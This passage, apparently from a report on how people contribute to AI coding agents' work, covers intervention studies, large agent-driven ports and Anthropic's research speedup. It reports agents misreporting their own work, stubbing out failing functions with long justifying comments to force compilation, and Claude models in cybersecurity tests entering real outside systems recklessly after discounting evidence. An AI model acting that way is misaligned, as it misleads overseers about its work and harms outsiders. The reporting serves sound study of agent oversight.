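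Novices also fall well short on partial success, which doesn't require a hard sign. They fail completely in 23% of sessions, compared with 8% or 9% for users at intermediate level and above. The whole gap is therefore unlikely to come from how often people ask for tests.

The results for sessions that ran into trouble are harder to interpret. Someone who runs tests constantly will record many small failures within minutes of causing them, while someone who never tests may record trouble only when the whole program stops working. If experts test more often, their troubled sessions could be easier to rescue, whatever the experts do next. A better study would rate expertise from the user's first message alone and judge success by what later happened to the code.

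Some evidence suggests how expertise could help. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, interviewed ten junior and ten senior engineers, gave the juniors a debugging task and had some of the seniors review the juniors' prompts. On unfamiliar work, juniors often relied on the agent too heavily, or tried to correct its errors without much idea of what was wrong. Seniors kept control by giving the agent detailed instructions, and used AI more selectively, for ideas or low-level tasks. An agent's failures can still be hard to understand, even for experienced users. The 12 interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) found that agents could report errors but rarely explained the causes.

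### Splitting the work into steps

Watching people work reveals more than a transcript does. In early 2025, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers work on 33 open issues in projects they had already contributed to (*Sharp Tools*, 2025). The developers used Cursor's agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in sessions of about an hour. They dropped four issues for outside reasons and were satisfied with the result on 16 of the other 29. The table shows their success rate by what they did.

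| What the developer did | Success rate if they did | Success rate if they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the agent one step at a time instead of the whole issue | 83% | 38% |
| Told the agent things they knew about the project | 64% | 29% |
| Wrote some of the code by hand | 79% | 33% |
| Debugged or tested by hand | 53% | 60% |

The developers chose their own methods, so the methods may not have caused these differences. One developer gave the agent whole issues when they were self-contained and split up the ones that touched several parts of the code. If others did the same, the whole-issue group had easier work, and splitting helps more than the measured difference. But a developer who already knows where a fault lies can easily divide the repair into steps, and would probably have done well either way.

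Such comparisons can mislead. In the last row of the table, testing by hand was associated with slightly lower success, but this doesn't mean that grounding checks are unhelpful, because people test more when they suspect that something is wrong.

Kumar and colleagues also found that developers passed on what they knew in 49% of prompts for new code and 65% of prompts for changes to the agent's code. Seeing a wrong answer seems to remind people of facts they hadn't thought to mention. If so, a longer initial specification can replace only some of the later corrections.

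Some useful knowledge never reached the agent. One developer saw that a test command was taking longer than usual and knew from experience that the tests were failing. The developer worked on the issue by hand, without stopping the agent or telling it, until the agent discovered the failure itself. A log of the session would contain no message from the developer about the failure.

These developers were mostly new to coding agents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far weaker than the models of late 2026. A current agent may be able to divide an hour-long issue into steps without help. The developers' knowledge of their projects is more likely to still be useful, because even a better model has no access to a team's reasons for choosing a particular library version unless somebody wrote them down.

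### What the interventions contain

In Anthropic's February study, 32% of interruptions gave Claude Code missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. So at least 14% of the interruptions had nothing to do with a mistake by the agent.

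Users push back after the agent has finished a turn far more often than they interrupt it. *SWE-chat* now contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of Claude Code turns and pushed back afterwards in about 46%, for a total of 50.2%. A model labelled the messages, and its pushback labels matched human labels 79% of the time. If it mislabelled pushback and other messages at the same rate, the true rate of pushback was about 43%.

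Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns in *SWE-chat*, while the February study found that it asked more often than users interrupted. The two studies may be counting different things. *SWE-chat*'s example of a question is a call to a dedicated question tool, but an agent can also end an ordinary reply with a question.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what people object to. It covers 20,574 sessions, including those in an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, and reports 16,118 episodes in which a developer's messages showed that the agent had gone wrong. An episode could have more than one label. The last column of the table is an interpretation that matches each problem to the inputs defined earlier.

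| What went wrong | Share of episodes | What a correction mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Agent broke an explicit instruction | 38% | The specification again |
| Agent misread what the user wanted | 27% | More specification |
| Agent misreported its own work | 23% | A grounding check |
| Code was faulty | 18% | A grounding check |
| Agent misunderstood the project or system | 12% | A premise check |
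| Agent did more than the task required | 10% | Limits on the task |
| Commands were malformed | 3% | A technical correction |

Many of these corrections repeat what the user had already said. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of the broken instructions, or about 28% of all episodes, to a failure to follow instructions. Of the misreadings, 44%, or about 12% of all episodes, followed a request with an important gap, such as a call for "pagination" that didn't say whether users should click through pages or keep scrolling. In these episodes, the user supplied something the agent may have had no other way to learn.

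A second model could handle many of the repeated instructions. *Wink* (2026) describes such a system, tested in a production environment that supports thousands of developers. In one case, a user asked the agent to review code with a particular tool, but the agent began reading the code itself. A monitoring model detected that the agent's actions didn't match the request and sent the agent a message to use the tool, which it then did. Without the monitor, a person might have had to write that message, and a log would have recorded it as a human contribution.

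Tang and colleagues report that 91% of the visibly resolved problems needed an explicit correction from the user. Their data include only episodes in which a developer objected, so they leave out any mistake that the agent fixed before the developer objected. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents rarely fix their own mistakes.

Prioritization and research taste hardly appear in these categories, because people usually decide which tasks to give an agent before a session begins, and the tasks they reject never become sessions. Counting objections in chat therefore understates how much people contribute through prioritization and taste, and Anthropic's 70% figure for planning decisions covers only planning within a session.

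People also want agents to consult them for reasons other than the agents' ability. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a pause before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. Stepping in before such changes is the third kind of intervention described earlier, where somebody has to answer for the result.

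### How the mix has changed

As models improved, agents needed fewer corrections, at least on some measures. Anthropic's February study found that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session at the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled. The intervention figure covers all sessions, so it doesn't show how much help the difficult tasks still needed.

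Tang and colleagues, whose data run from September 2024 to April 2026, also find that problems became less frequent overall. Broken instructions and false reports by the agent made up a growing share of the remaining problems, though they too may have become less frequent. The change suggests that people now spend less of their effort on faulty code and more on whether the agent did what they asked and described its work truthfully.

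The work also changed. In Anthropic's June study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. The share for running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. The estimated price of the average task on a freelance market rose by 27%.

People in *SWE-chat* objected about as often in September 2026 as in January, perhaps because their tasks had become more ambitious. If half of all prompts were objections in both months but each prompt set off twice as much work in September, people would have objected half as often per unit of work. Users may also have raised their standards, or agents may still make about as many errors that people notice.

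Logs record only the problems that somebody noticed. In *SWE-chat*, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, and they kept 65% of the agent's code, compared with 56% when both the person and the agent wrote code. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines in the code from these sessions, about three times the rate in jointly written code and four times the rate in code that people wrote alone. Users may have kept more of the agent's code because it was better, or because they examined it less closely.

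### Why a count of interventions doesn't show that they were needed

OpenAI reports that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. It takes this as evidence that agents still need significant human steering. That may be so, but people could also have intervened this often if the agents had needed no help.

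Suppose researchers give agents 100 such tasks, 60 succeed, and people intervene in 33 of the successes. The log would look the same whether the interventions helped, made no difference or did harm. If all 33 would have failed without help, the agents alone would have completed 27 tasks, and intervening added 33. If all 33 would have succeeded anyway, the agents alone would have completed 60, and intervening added nothing. The agents alone might even have completed more than 60, if people spoiled some of the 40 tasks that failed.

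Comparing runs with and without human intervention won't show how much people contribute, because people tend to step in when a run is going badly. Those runs may succeed less often than the rest even if every intervention helps. A run without interventions may also depend on work a person did beforehand, such as the plan and checks that the METR employee writes before his agents start.

Another set of Anthropic usage data comes closer to comparing attended with unattended work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that when programs sent requests directly to Claude, it succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimates that in conversations on Claude's website, the success rate would fall to half at about 19 hours, and its researchers attribute the difference to users' ability to correct the model's course. Under the simple model of fatal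 errors described earlier, a horizon 5.4 times as long would mean that users catch and repair about 82% of those errors.

That probably gives the users too much credit. People bring different tasks to a conversation than programs send, and they can split a long task into much easier requests. Success also falls slowly as tasks get longer. For requests sent by programs, it fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks over five hours. With such a gradual decline, a small difference in success rates corresponds to a large difference in task length, as it does with METR's horizons.

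A company with its own agents could measure the value of interventions more directly by splitting runs as Li and colleagues did, but for a few hundred ordinary corrections instead of one stalled run. Someone would grade both results of each split without knowing which one included the correction, and the average difference would be the value of an intervention in that kind of work. This would mostly take computing time, as long as the copies couldn't send emails, spend money or change live systems.

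## Case reports of long projects

Case reports can cover work that session logs miss, such as choosing the project, building the tests and fixing bugs that reach users. Most of the detailed reports concern rewrites of existing programs, where agents could check their work against an oracle (a source of correct results).

### Bun's move to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It contained 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and many of its crashes came from code that released memory too early or twice. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, had agents using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at customer prices and estimates that three engineers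 who knew the code would have needed a year.

Sumner decided to translate everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to join the old and new parts. He also chose a nearly literal translation, so his team would still recognise the code. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, had Claude record the rules in a guide, and tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. In the full run, up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent translated a file, two reviewed the change, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers didn't see the translator's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

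Two minutes into the full run, agents that shared a copy of the code began discarding one another's changes. Sumner had Claude edit the instructions to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that caused errors and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within hours the agents stopped doing this. This second intervention may only have saved time, since the tests would eventually have exposed an empty function. The first was more necessary, because agents that keep deleting each other's work make little progress.

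For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output, and when something went wrong he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code. Changing one sentence in the instructions could affect thousands of later edits.

Bun's test suite did most of the checking. It is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite makes about 1.39 million checks. Two days after the first run on the project's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed by hand that the servers were running the tests and not skipping them.

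The tests still missed 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig runs the code inside an assertion (a statement that something must be true) in every build, but the Rust version drops it from release builds. The dropped code tracked files for automatic page reloading, so that feature worked in debug builds but broke for some users. Another fault arose because an agent used a placeholder of 64 where the original value was 2,048, and wrote in a comment that it would be replaced later. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. A reviewer could have caught this by searching the code for placeholders, without knowing anything about Bun. Sumner also counts 128 old bugs that the new version fixes.

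### GitHub's Copilot runtime

A team led by the Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub gradually moved the Copilot runtime, the harness behind GitHub's coding agent, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by Toub's accounting, the project used about $120,000 of model time and roughly three weeks of his own time. He estimates that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

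The team replaced one component at a time in the live product. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 sets of changes, and the team shipped 135 releases along the way. The old program served as the specification, but Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss things an old system does that nobody wrote down. Gradual replacement helps because if users complain after a release that changed one component, the team knows where to look. After a port that changes everything at once, the fault could be anywhere in the program.

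GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that let programs in other languages use the runtime. The $120,000 figure doesn't include their time. Nobody read all the new code. Toub would have had to read more than 50,000 lines every working day to finish in the three weeks he spent on the project, so the team must have relied on tests and automated review for much of it.

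### A C compiler from 16 agents

A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler for the language C. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor.

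Each agent chose a task, claimed it by writing a small file that the others could see, did the work, merged it with theirs and started again in a fresh session. Nobody answered questions or approved steps, and no agent was in charge. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' environment. He collected compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build well-known programs, and watched for mistakes so that he could add tests for them. Because agents would spend hours running tests, he added a fast option that ran only a 1% or 10% sample. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up an automatic check to block changes that did this.

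Carlini's most valuable intervention may have come when the agents started compiling Linux. Until then, each had worked on a different failing test. Linux was a single huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. He wrote a new test that used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. It compiled a random selection of the files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting system worked, the bug was not in the selected files. If it failed, recompiling some of those files with GCC narrowed the search.

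If one file in 4,096 is at fault and each round halves the candidates, the search takes only 12 rounds. Random selections also led different agents to different bugs, so they could work in parallel again. Some faults appeared only when two particular files went through the agents' compiler together, and finding these required a further search over pairs.

InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) has a fair title. The agents worked unattended in each session, but Carlini oversaw the project as a whole, changing the tests after seeing what went wrong.

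Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining faults, but more effort eventually stopped helping because fixes often broke something else. Linux on ordinary PCs needs a start-up program of at most 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced one of more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that part instead. The agents' compiler also produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all its optimizations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner concluded that design and stewardship matter more once agents automate coding.

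### Where the oracles came from

In all three projects, the oracle was largely the product of earlier human work.

| Project | Time and model cost | Main oracle | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 11 days, $165,000 | Bun's test suite | Bun's developers, before the port |
| Copilot runtime | 14.5 weeks, $120,000 | The old runtime and automated tests | GitHub's developers |
| C compiler | 2 weeks, $20,000 | Public test suites and GCC | Compiler developers, with additions by Carlini |

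The costs in the table don't include making the oracle. *Grit* is an extreme example. Chacon, inspired by the compiler project, used agents to rewrite Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, which thousands of people had built over 20 years. The new version passes the original's entire test suite. A company with an old program and few tests would have to write the tests first or pay people to check the port by hand.

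A person can direct the work closely or loosely even with a good oracle. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who ported part of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, a web browser. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output, which is about as exact as an oracle can be. The developer still chose what to port and in what order, and used hundreds of small prompts to produce 25,000 lines of Rust. The port also took about two weeks. Bun's port was 20 times as large but used a later model, so comparing them doesn't establish how many of the Ladybird prompts were necessary.

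Choosing the oracle, the test used to judge whether a program is correct, is part of specifying the program. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, ported Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, from 648,000 lines of Rust to 41,000 lines of Python, and used public benchmarks for agents to guide the work. Python needs fewer lines for the same job, but a port could also drop features that the benchmark tasks never use without lowering its score. Only someone who knows the program's users can decide whether losing those features matters.

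Oracles also go out of date. In November 2026, Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, on several new Rust versions of it. In a little over three weeks, curl's developers had fixed just over 200 bugs, and none of the Rust versions had those fixes. Even when a port matches the old program on the day it is made, somebody has to decide whether to keep adding later changes from the original.

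### Research software and correct science

The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* summarises a 2026 field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects, mostly in biology. People set the goals and decided how to validate the results, and agents wrote the code. A scientific question can remain open even when a port matches the old program almost perfectly.

Some projects needed little human judgement. Agents cut the running time of HI.SIM, which simulates genetic data, by about 31% without changing its output, so comparing outputs was enough to check the work. For hifiasm, which assembles a genome from short fragments, the researcher tested the agent's changes on data the agent had not used while making them, which guarded against speedups that worked only on the agent's test data. The agent cut hifiasm's running time on real human data by nearly 15%.

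The rustar-aligner project was harder to judge. It rebuilds STAR, a program that finds where short pieces of genetic sequence belong in a genome. On 10,000 single sequences from yeast, the two programs agreed on 99.815% and differed on about 18. At the same rate, an experiment with 30 million sequences would have about 55,000 differences. Whether these matter depends on the purpose of the experiment and whether they cluster in the genes under study. A biologist has to decide, and comparing the results with STAR's isn't enough because STAR may be the one that is wrong.

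The most instructive errors occurred in bayesm, a statistics package that agents rewrote in Rust. In one method, an agent wrote code that used 1/x where it should have used the control parameter x. Any test that set x to 1 would have missed this. Tests that compared the new program's results with the old one's missed a second bug, which the researchers found by making thousands of datasets with known answers.

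This method, simulation-based calibration, works for programs that estimate an unknown quantity by producing many plausible values for it. The researcher picks a true value at random from the range the model assumes, generates data from it and gives the data to the program. The researcher then counts how many of the program's L plausible values fall below the true one. If the program is correct, that count r is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to L:

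P(r = k) = 1 / (L + 1)

A chart of the counts over thousands of datasets should therefore be flat. A slope means the estimates are systematically too high or too low. The chart for bayesm sloped before the fix and was roughly flat afterwards.

Here the researchers built a way to check results without relying on the old program. An agent could probably have run the same calibration if asked, so the human contribution was knowing that agreement with the old results wasn't enough. Another method in the package used a wrongly scaled correction factor but still produced plausible results. Philip Ewels led RustQC, which combines 15 quality-control tools and cut one job from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes. He warns that agents sound persuasive and confident even when they are wrong, so their mistakes are easy to miss. He built a separate set of tests and never let the models judge their own accuracy.

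People outside a project can also change its direction. FastQC's developer declined to replace the tool, which checks genetic data, with a faster Rust version. The team then added its improvements to the original Java program, which became three times as fast, matching the Rust version. Users got the speedup without having to move to a new program.

Newer models have already taken over some of this work. An attempt to move MHCflurry, an immunology program, to a newer software library failed in early 2025. A later attempt succeeded, with Claude Code and Codex taking turns as developer and reviewer. Sergey Feldman, the project's developer, blames the first failure on the models of the time. But the field report found agents well suited to writing code that runs, so this success is weaker evidence about whether newer models can tell when the science is wrong.

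### Ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight processors of a set type. The oracle is a clock and a quality score, but they measure an idea only after somebody has tried it. Choosing what to try still takes research taste.

In April 2026 METR analysed the contest's 77 records, set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. With Claude Code's help, METR classified each record by how original its idea was and where the idea came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the contest made it 1.6 times faster. These factors multiply to give the total speedup, apart from rounding.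 On a logarithmic scale, imports account for just over half of the progress and inventions for about a seventh.

Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 are credited to a person and an AI agent together. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none used an idea invented for the contest. Shallow ideas can still be valuable, since shallow and moderate records together produced a speedup of about 21 times. One agent also checked a premise and found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had noticed.

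Four records are too few to show that agents have worse ideas than people. About a third of all records since January 2025 used invented ideas, so four records picked at random would include none about 20% of the time. METR also doesn't know how much the human partners directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much computing the agents used. All four records predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6. The experiments on research taste described earlier also leave it uncertain whether people have better ideas than agents, since experts picked the better idea no more often than chance.

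### Four thousand mathematics problems

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 is the strongest case of long, difficult work with little human input. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). So for most problems, nobody suggested a new approach halfway through or told the model it was stuck. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%.

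People had already chosen the problems. An open problem usually comes with an exact statement and with mathematicians' opinion that an answer would be interesting, so people had supplied much of the specification and some of the research taste before anyone wrote a prompt. A yield of 9% is also more useful here than elsewhere, because any solution to an open problem is welcome, whereas a company that ports one program needs that program to work.

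People also had to deal with errors after release. A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

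Such a program is almost perfectly reliable at checking whether a proof is valid. It can't check whether the formal statement at the top is the problem mathematicians had in mind, so someone still has to compare the two, which takes far less work than checking the proof. The other 400 or so manuscripts had no checkable code, so confirming them takes more work from expert readers or other models.

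### A false belief about where the work took place

Grounding checks can also concern an agent's surroundings. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

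The false premise came from people. The models' error was to hold on to it when the evidence pointed the other way. Bayes' rule describes how such evidence should change a belief:

odds of "real" after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if real) / P(evidence if simulated)

Suppose an agent starts by assigning a 1% chance that its surroundings are real, because its instructions describe a simulation and are usually right. It then sees something 50 times as likely in a real system as in a simulation, which raises the chance to about one in three. A simulation is still more likely, but acting on that assumption could harm outsiders, while stopping to ask takes a few minutes.

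A person watching these runs could have stopped them, but only after coming to doubt that the test was closed off from the internet. Someone who had set up the test and believed it was closed off might have explained the evidence away too. It would have been safer to try to reach the internet from the test machine before the run began, since the result doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A script can do this check if someone thinks to require it.

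### Selection, interests and missing comparisons

People tend to write up projects that worked. The failed MHCflurry port became public as background to a success, and companies have little reason to describe a rewrite they abandoned. Reports that also count failures are more informative. Microsoft reported a success rate of 67.9% for 878 sets of changes that its coding agent proposed to the core code of .NET, the company's software platform, compared with 87.1% for its own staff. The agent's rate partly reflects human work, because people chose its tasks and reviewed its changes.

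Most of the authors also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic owns Bun and employs both Sumner and Carlini. Toub works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and OpenAI helped write the report on research software. Critics can have interests too. Andrew Kelley created Zig, the language that Bun abandoned, and in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) he recalls Sumner as an eager beginner whose early engineering was mediocre.

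Bun's code and the compiler's are public, so outsiders can check some of the claims, but not how long the work would have taken without AI, which each author estimated. Sumner adds that his team would never have spent a year on the rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The three engineer-years therefore measure the size of the work, and the rewrite's value to Bun could be much smaller.

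None of these projects was also run without the person. The compiler project comes closest to a controlled comparison, because Carlini gave it to several models. Opus 4.5 wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large program, while Opus 4.6 wrote one that built Linux. The same project could also be used to measure Carlini's contribution. Two groups of agents would work unsupervised, one with only the tests he had on the first day and the other with his final set, including the comparison with GCC. The difference between the two compilers would show how much his additions helped after he saw the agents fail. Each run would cost about $20,000 at early 2026 prices.

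## How much AI speeds up research inside the labs

The most detailed public evidence on how much AI speeds up a whole research organisation comes from Anthropic. It consists of staff surveys, counts of merged code and an outside assessment by METR. OpenAI's usage data show how long its agents run, but not how much they speed up its research. Case reports can't show the overall speedup because they describe single projects, usually successful ones.

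Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's effective output, as if that person did everything that much faster. R&D speedup is the factor by which AI multiplies the overall pace of research. It is usually smaller than researcher uplift because experiments also need computing power, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster.

### What Anthropic's staff report

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models at the time. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as without AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The question covered projects they would have worked on regardless, so the answers should exclude work that people do only because an agent makes it easy. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many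 respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR's first trial supports that caution, since the developers in it believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

Other surveys give very different numbers. In *wunan's shortform*, a forum thread, wunan reports that an earlier survey of Anthropic's power users had a median of 2 and a mean above 3, though the thread also contains doubts about both figures. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites informal reports of about 12 from Anthropic staff using internal models. These numbers come from different people answering different questions, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

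The fourfold figure is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own view of its pace. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview (a document on the model's abilities and risks), the company put the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling of overall progress due to AI and said the gains were "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, quotes the passage.

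A rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows the tension. If U is researcher uplift and C is the increase in computing power for experiments, then

R&D speedup = U^0.55 × C^0.45

With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 4 would make research 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. An uplift of 2 would give a speedup of just under 1.5, which fits the April statement better. Either the staff overestimated their gains or faster researchers matter less than the formula assumes. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. He suggests that Anthropic leave such surveys out of future system cards if it doesn't find them informative.

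### Whether a model could replace a researcher

Anthropic has also asked staff whether a model could do a colleague's job. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to rule this out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

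In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who each put it at 1%.

Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. However, nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misread the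 question too, so the follow-up could only lower the number of higher answers.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction described the survey as a main input on "ruling out" a dangerous level of capability, and the table with the crucial question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that staff could judge how far better tools would take a model they had barely used. The sample was also small. Even if the 16 respondents were a random sample of staff, five higher answers would be compatible with 11% to 59% of all staff holding that view. METR recommended surveying more people, using neutral wording and letting respondents answer with any percentage.

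METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It also objected that replacing researchers is the wrong thing to rule out, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose only the direction. A survey about replacement covers unattended work, so it could miss a large speedup in research that people still supervise.

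### Execution and judgement

Anthropic's tests support the distinction it drew in April. The company has each new model speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance, so this is a test of execution.

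In a larger project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment themselves. The agents' method then failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

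To test its models' judgement, Anthropic used records of researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. Its staff picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed a model only the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's next step. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

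People had chosen badly at each of those moments, so their choices were easy to beat. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, models had the better suggestion only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview makes the better choice 64% of the time on detours and 20% of the time elsewhere, it would do better than the researcher more than half the time overall only if at least 68% of the researcher's decisions were detours. It could still be useful as a second opinion, but the researcher would have to recognise when to follow it. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess what would have happened.

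### From eight times the code to research output

Counting code avoids relying on staff's estimates of their own speed. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa, writing in his own name, tried to work out what the increase implies for researcher uplift, but others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

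Kwa uses a production function, which is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. One input is code (N). The other (O) is everything else a researcher does, such as planning experiments, interpreting them and discussing them with colleagues. If β is the share of time that coding took before AI, the simplest version is

research output = N^β × O^(1−β)

Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. Research output is then the square root of N × O, the same formula METR used for its engineer who writes both documents and code. If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. With Greenblatt's exponent for labour, the R&D speedup is 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. By the same formula, output would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace of research.

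The square root is one possible assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists call this substitutability. It is high if a researcher with no good hypothesis can test 20 mediocre ones instead, and low if untested code is useless until somebody has thought about what it should do.

In the extreme case, experiments require code and other work in fixed proportions. Suppose each experiment takes one day of coding and one day of other work, so a researcher finishes five experiments in ten days. If AI makes coding instant, the researcher can spend all ten days on the other work and finish ten experiments. Ten experiments require only twice as much code as five, so code output can at most double. In general, if coding took a share β of the researcher's time before AI, code output can grow by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − β).

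Kwa rules out such strict dependence because code output rose eightfold. That conclusion requires that people wrote the extra code because research needed it. If three quarters of the code did nothing for research, useful code only doubled, and strict dependence is still possible.

Between the extremes, Kwa uses a more general formula in which σ measures substitutability:

research output = [β × N^ρ + (1 − β) × O^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

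The square-root formula applies when σ = 1. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code would imply at other values of σ, if researchers divide their time optimally.

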